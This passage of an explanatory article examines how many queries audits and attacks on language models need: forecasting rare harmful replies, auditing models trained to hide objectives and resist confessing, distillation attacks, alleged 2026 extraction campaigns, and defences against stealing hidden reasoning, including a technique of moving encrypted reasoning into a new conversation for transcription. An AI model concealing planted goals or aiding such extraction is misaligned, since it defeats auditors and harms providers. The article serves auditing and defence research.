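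Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these errors must involve very small probabilities, because the forecast and actual probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average.

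The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests used the model's token probabilities. A tester who sees only text must sample many replies to each query. In a smaller text-only experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. In three quarters of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

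The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, and the experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold. It is unlikely to reveal a password-like trigger, because if the model behaves normally on every query without the password, the ten highest probabilities don't show how it behaves when the password is present.

### Auditing for a hidden objective

A hidden objective can be easier to find than a secret trigger because it may influence many ordinary replies. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its replies were graded, and to conceal this aim. They asked four teams with different levels of access to find out what was wrong with the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded, though four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from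 that of skill. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, could recover it.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat audits many times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. They audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

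| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Starting the model's reply, sampling user messages or completing raw text, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Starting the model's reply, many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Sampling user messages, many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing raw text, many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
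| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

These rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a harmless model, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the agent could make ten guesses.

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

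### More queries or richer access

In AuditBench, varied prompts helped more than access to the model's internals. Tools that use the internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, and on average lowered it for models with the stronger training against confessing. These tools helped more in some cases. For one easy model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful audits from 1 to 8 out of 16, while sending many varied prompts raised it to 15.

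The varied prompts also meant more queries. A second model wrote the prompts and the tool sent them all, but neither the prompts nor the replies counted towards the agent's 25,000 tokens. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from better prompts and how much from more of them. Agents that could start the model's reply or have it complete raw text, but had to write each prompt themselves, did no better than with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion, the agents never used it.

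AuditBench gave every audit the same budget, so it provides no convergence curve. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) provide part of one in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, for the 14 models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. They trained a fresh copy of Llama on each model's replies to everyday requests, using the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The copies picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. An auditor who read three answers to direct questions identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the originals. The gap narrowed when the auditor read more answers.

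The auditor needs much more than the three answers. Training each copy took 2,000 steps of 16 examples, or up to 32,000 replies from the original model. The auditor also needs a suitable base model, because the copies produced confessions much less often when they started from a different, smaller Llama model.

Collecting more answers also raises the chance of getting a false confession. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, its copy falsely confessed in at most 1.5% of answers. The rate reached 16.5% for the other two, emotional attachment and self-promotion. At that rate, three independent answers would include at least one false confession 42% of the time.

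Auditing agents don't always use all the queries they have. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looking for hidden biases used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns, despite instructions to use most or all of them. It spent the most turns on age bias, which it was worst at identifying, and the fewest on race bias, which it was best at identifying. The agent may have spent more turns on age bias because that bias was harder to find, so this result doesn't show that extra turns are useless.

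Knowing what to look for can matter more than having more queries or greater access to the model. When Lamerton and Roger ran audits through ordinary queries, they found no hidden loyalty until the auditor knew whom the model favoured. Even then, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time.

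## Copying a model's capabilities through its outputs

Unlike a search for a secret trigger, which ends when the tester finds it, copying a language model's skills has no clear end point. The target is the model's behaviour across an enormous range of requests, and a closer copy is almost always possible. The usual method is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes an extraction attack when a competitor does it without permission, through the interface that ordinary customers use.

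The attacker sends the teacher many prompts, saves the replies, and adjusts the student's weights so that the student is more likely to give the same replies to those prompts. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, so the attacker doesn't need to recover the teacher's weights.

### The learning curve

The convergence curve for distillation is a learning curve, which plots the student's performance against the number of replies it was trained on. Such curves usually rise steeply and then flatten. Suppose a student trails its teacher by 24 percentage points on a test after 1,000 queries. Four of those points come from limits that more replies cannot remove, such as the student's smaller size, and each tenfold increase in queries halves the rest.

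| Queries | Gap to the teacher | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 points | |
| 10,000 | 14 points | 10 points |
| 100,000 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 1 million | 6.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 million | 5.25 points | 1.25 points |

On this invented curve, it takes about 2.1 million queries to narrow the gap to 6 points and 21 million to narrow it to 5. No number of queries narrows it below 4, so the budget depends mostly on how good a copy the attacker wants. Fano's inequality gives little help in setting a minimum budget here, because many different students can be good enough. Each skill also has its own curve, so a student can nearly match the teacher at arithmetic and still be far behind at programming.

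### Choosing queries and filtering replies

The easiest prompts to get are public ones. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took prompts from 12 public collections, including real chatbot conversations, school mathematics problems and science questions. Four of the six attacks they compared use prompts directly from these collections. A fifth, Model Leeching, puts each prompt into a template. The sixth, QEDKS, starts with seed questions and expands them through templates and follow-up questions.

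An attacker can also look for inputs on which the copy is likely to be wrong. DFME, an attack on image classifiers, trains a separate network to invent images on which the copy and the original model disagree as much as possible. It needs no real images but a great many queries. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use a figure of 20 million queries for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs.

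The attacks Liu and colleagues compared also use the replies differently. The simplest, SeqKD, trains the student directly on the teacher's text. SODA pairs the teacher's reply with one of the student's own and trains the student to prefer the teacher's. GAD trains a second network to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and uses that network's output to improve the student.

Attackers often clean the replies or discard some of them before training. In mathematics and programming, they can keep only correct answers and code that passes a test. If the teacher solves 60% of the problems, collecting 10,000 correct solutions takes about 16,700 queries. Some attackers also ask the teacher to grade or tidy the replies, which adds queries but no new examples.

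### Suitable data against clever queries

Published attacks that seem efficient often start with examples similar to the target's training data, so it is hard to tell whether the data or the choice of queries explains their success. Shafran and colleagues separated the two by altering the target. The original model still answered inputs that resembled its training data, but a second model with unrelated decision boundaries answered all others.

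A model can take more queries to copy even when its task is no harder. If a model divides a plane along a straight line through the origin, two data points taken anywhere are enough to find the slope. If the line also changes direction once on each side of the region that matters, and the attacker does not know where that region is, the model has five unknowns and the attacker needs at least six points. A second change on each side raises the minimum to ten. The attacker needs the extra queries because they have to sample areas that are irrelevant to the task.

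In the experiments, access to suitable data affected the copy's accuracy more than the rule for choosing queries did. Adding unrelated data helped little. An attacker without suitable data could compensate only by sending many more queries, because random inputs rarely resemble real ones. Shafran and colleagues estimate the chance that a random input does so at one in ten million for their CIFAR-10 models.

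They also compared the cost of querying the target with that of Amazon's labelling service, which would charge $2,400 to label all 60,000 images. DFME's 20 million queries would be cheaper only if each cost less than $0.00012. An attacker who already had 3,000 suitable images, enough to copy the model in their experiments, could pay up to 80 cents per query without exceeding $2,400. They conclude that the target often serves as little more than a labelling service, and that people exaggerate the practical threat from extraction.

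That conclusion is weaker for language models. A person can label a photograph for a few cents but might need hours to write a good answer to a difficult programming request, so a model that only labels prompts can save a competitor a lot of money. The finding about suitable data seems more likely to hold for language models. For a company that wants a better assistant, the most suitable prompts are those that real customers send.

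### A benchmark with matched budgets

Distillation papers use different models, prompts and budgets, so their results are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues therefore kept these the same for all six attacks as far as each method allowed. The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the student started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the attacker saw only text. Most comparisons used 1,000 queries. For four of the attacks, they also trained new students with 100 and 10,000 queries, giving three points on each learning curve.

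The student was measured on how well it did its tasks, how closely it matched the teacher, and how much it repeated itself. The ranking of the attacks changed with the measure, so the most efficient attack for building a useful assistant may not be the most efficient for predicting the teacher's behaviour.

The benchmark also covers ten defences, tested with two Qwen models. Three try to detect an attack from the queries alone, and three alter replies so that a student learns less from them. Another three hide a statistical signal in the replies that the owner can later detect in the student. The tenth sends test questions to a finished model to judge whether it derives from the teacher. Each defence's effectiveness varied with the attack, so success against one attack does not show that a defence raises the query budget in general.

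Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the hidden signals by paraphrasing the replies or translating them into French and back before training. Weakening the signals could make the student less capable and less similar to the teacher. An attacker who wants to avoid detection may therefore have to accept a worse copy or collect more replies.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

Outside the laboratory, the main evidence comes from companies that say competitors have copied their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of sending over 16 million exchanges (one query each) to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven companies and gives counts for five.

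| Company | Period | Exchanges, at least |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |

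Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. The requests focused on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Alibaba's campaign is the largest Anthropic has measured. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already accused the company in June over activity between 22 April and 5 June. According to the September report, each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Alibaba then allegedly used the transcripts to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

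Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used a different source of prompts, forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as their own models'. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but allegedly replayed their sessions through Claude afterwards. If Shafran and colleagues' finding applies to language models, these real requests were probably better training material than prompts the companies could have invented.

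OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The activity began at a low volume in early July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests with the same extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI also found related prompts across more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped the activity by 28 July. It attributes a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot, but does not know whether one organisation was behind the whole campaign.

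In February, Google had reported a smaller campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, claimed in a joint warning that six Chinese companies had been distilling American models illicitly for almost two years, according to Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies advise developers to monitor for distillation, alter replies when they suspect it, and share information with one another.

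### Denials and doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet, the ministry argued that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. That month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to know whether Moonshot had copied his company's models.

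Outsiders cannot easily check the attributions. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of a link to Moonshot. Anthropic gives more detail about its methods, but the account records are private. Anthropic also has a stake in the policy debate, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep them.

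Even if the attributions are right, they don't establish how much the student models gained. In a commentary first published by Lawfare, Sokhansanj urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models. The most direct test would be to train the same student with and without the harvested replies and compare the results, but only the accused companies have the data and models to do this.

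OpenAI described a narrower experiment on its own models in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy received the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other received what a customer would normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the first copy usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only when both copies could use the largest amount of computation tested, and did worse when they had less.

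OpenAI still takes the results to suggest that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results give that view mixed support, because further training reversed the advantage at lower levels of computation. The experiment also compares two kinds of distillation, so it does not measure how much a student gains from distillation overall.

### Why exchange counts are not minimum budgets

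The 151 million exchanges are not an estimate of how many queries it takes to copy Claude, because much of the traffic in these campaigns had purposes other than collecting new examples. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least some of them. The rest may have been used only to answer customers.

Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The resellers that supply such accounts mix distillers' traffic with requests from unrelated customers, partly to make detection harder. Both kinds of mixing make it difficult to assign each exchange to the right company, and Anthropic does not publish an error range for its counts.

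Repetition, cleanup and testing also inflate the query totals. In February, Anthropic described variations of a single prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. These can still collect useful replies if each contains a different problem, but near-duplicates usually add less than new material. Zhipu used most of its more than 3 million exchanges over ten days to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Another company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, just to find out which techniques would extract Claude's reasoning.

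The remaining exchanges covered many skills, so their total is larger than the budget for any one skill. An agent that edits software also sends a new request after each step, so a single task can take dozens of exchanges. A company with cheap access has little reason to stop at the minimum number of queries, since even a small improvement in its model may be worth more than the extra queries cost.

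Counts can also be too low. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A buyer of transcripts sends no queries, and a vendor can sell the same transcript to several companies. The figures also leave out accounts that Anthropic failed to detect and replies that the same companies collected from other developers' models.

Anthropic says its own research achieved substantial gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested, but it does not give a number. The public benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers only up to 10,000 queries. Alibaba would have sent that many in about five minutes at its alleged peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. No published learning curve for a frontier model covers the range between those scales, which would be needed to estimate the required query budget.

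The counts from different providers are not comparable. OpenAI's 16,000 requests include only those with a certain extraction pattern over two days, while Anthropic's totals include all the exchanges it attributed to a campaign over as long as three months. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI also gives no success rate.

### Limits on accounts and traffic

A provider can hinder a campaign by making accounts harder to open and closing them sooner. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts, averaging at most about 860 exchanges a day each. If every account lasted only two hours at that rate, it would send about 71 exchanges, and an attacker would need more than two million accounts to reach 151 million exchanges. Sending faster would reduce that number but make the accounts easier to notice.

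A cap on each account's daily use is less effective, because an attacker can spread the traffic across more accounts. Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests came through 5,380 accounts, on average fewer than six a day from each. The 4,000 users in OpenAI's count sent an average of about four extraction requests each over two days. Caps low enough to catch these users would also stop many ordinary customers.

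Providers look for patterns across accounts, such as similar wording, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. This is harder when the requests come from real customers, because their content is ordinary use and the provider has to rely more on how the requests arrive. Anthropic asks suspicious accounts to verify their identity and tries to trace a whole network to one organisation before acting, so that it can ban the accounts together.

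A stronger defence on one model can also push an attacker to another. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, then gave up and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another US developer. The defence worked for Fable, but it increased the effort Zhipu needed to acquire the skill only by the effort of switching models.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. These transcripts are valuable for training because they contain steps that the final answer leaves out, so providers now usually show customers only a summary. The model still needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, so OpenAI's interface gives the customer's software an encrypted copy to send back with the next request.

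Attackers found that they could move the encrypted copy to a new conversation and ask the model to transcribe it. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the model could already read the contents. According to Tom's Hardware, the August paper *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes a related method, in which an attacker passes a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker one from the same provider. The researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer carry out the attacks after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report.

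Anthropic now restricts changes to the conversation around a model's hidden reasoning. According to its *Preserved thinking*, new accounts using Claude Fable 5.1 and several other recent models can't edit the earlier messages, tools or system prompt during a conversation. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the restriction applies to all API accounts. Developers of some legitimate software that makes such edits have had to adapt.

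OpenAI tested its new protections with automated attackers that adapted to the model's replies. OpenAI reports that attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its initial protections, but 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDiario.

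| Reasoning the attacker wants | Attempts per success before | Attempts per success after |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 1.9 | 500 |
| From the current request | 4.4 | 111 |

These budgets assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. If 0.2% of techniques worked every time and the rest never did, the average success rate would be the same, but an attacker would need about 500 attempts to find a working technique and only one attempt per transcript after that. The company that tried 12,000 techniques on Claude searched in this way, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The higher budget lasts only if the provider finds and blocks such a technique quickly.

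### Anthropic's claimed reduction of 90 to 99%

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that its safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Z.ai, which Anthropic named as a distiller, did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and penalties for persistent offenders, including bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. The charges make a long search for a working technique more expensive, but they also affect customers whom the classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic puts that error rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000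 blocked requests per million legitimate ones.

The reduction is Anthropic's own measurement, not an independent audit, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so any method it misses would make the reduction look larger than it is. The figure also excludes final answers, which a student model can still learn from, and anything the same companies collect from other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic acknowledges it doesn't know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques.

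Cutting the training data by 90% also doesn't cut the copied ability by 90%. On the invented learning curve, a student trails the teacher by 5.25 points after training on 10 million replies, 6.5 points after 1 million, and 9 points after 100,000. A tenfold cut would hurt a small campaign more, widening the gap from 14 points to 24 if it went from 10,000 replies to 1,000.
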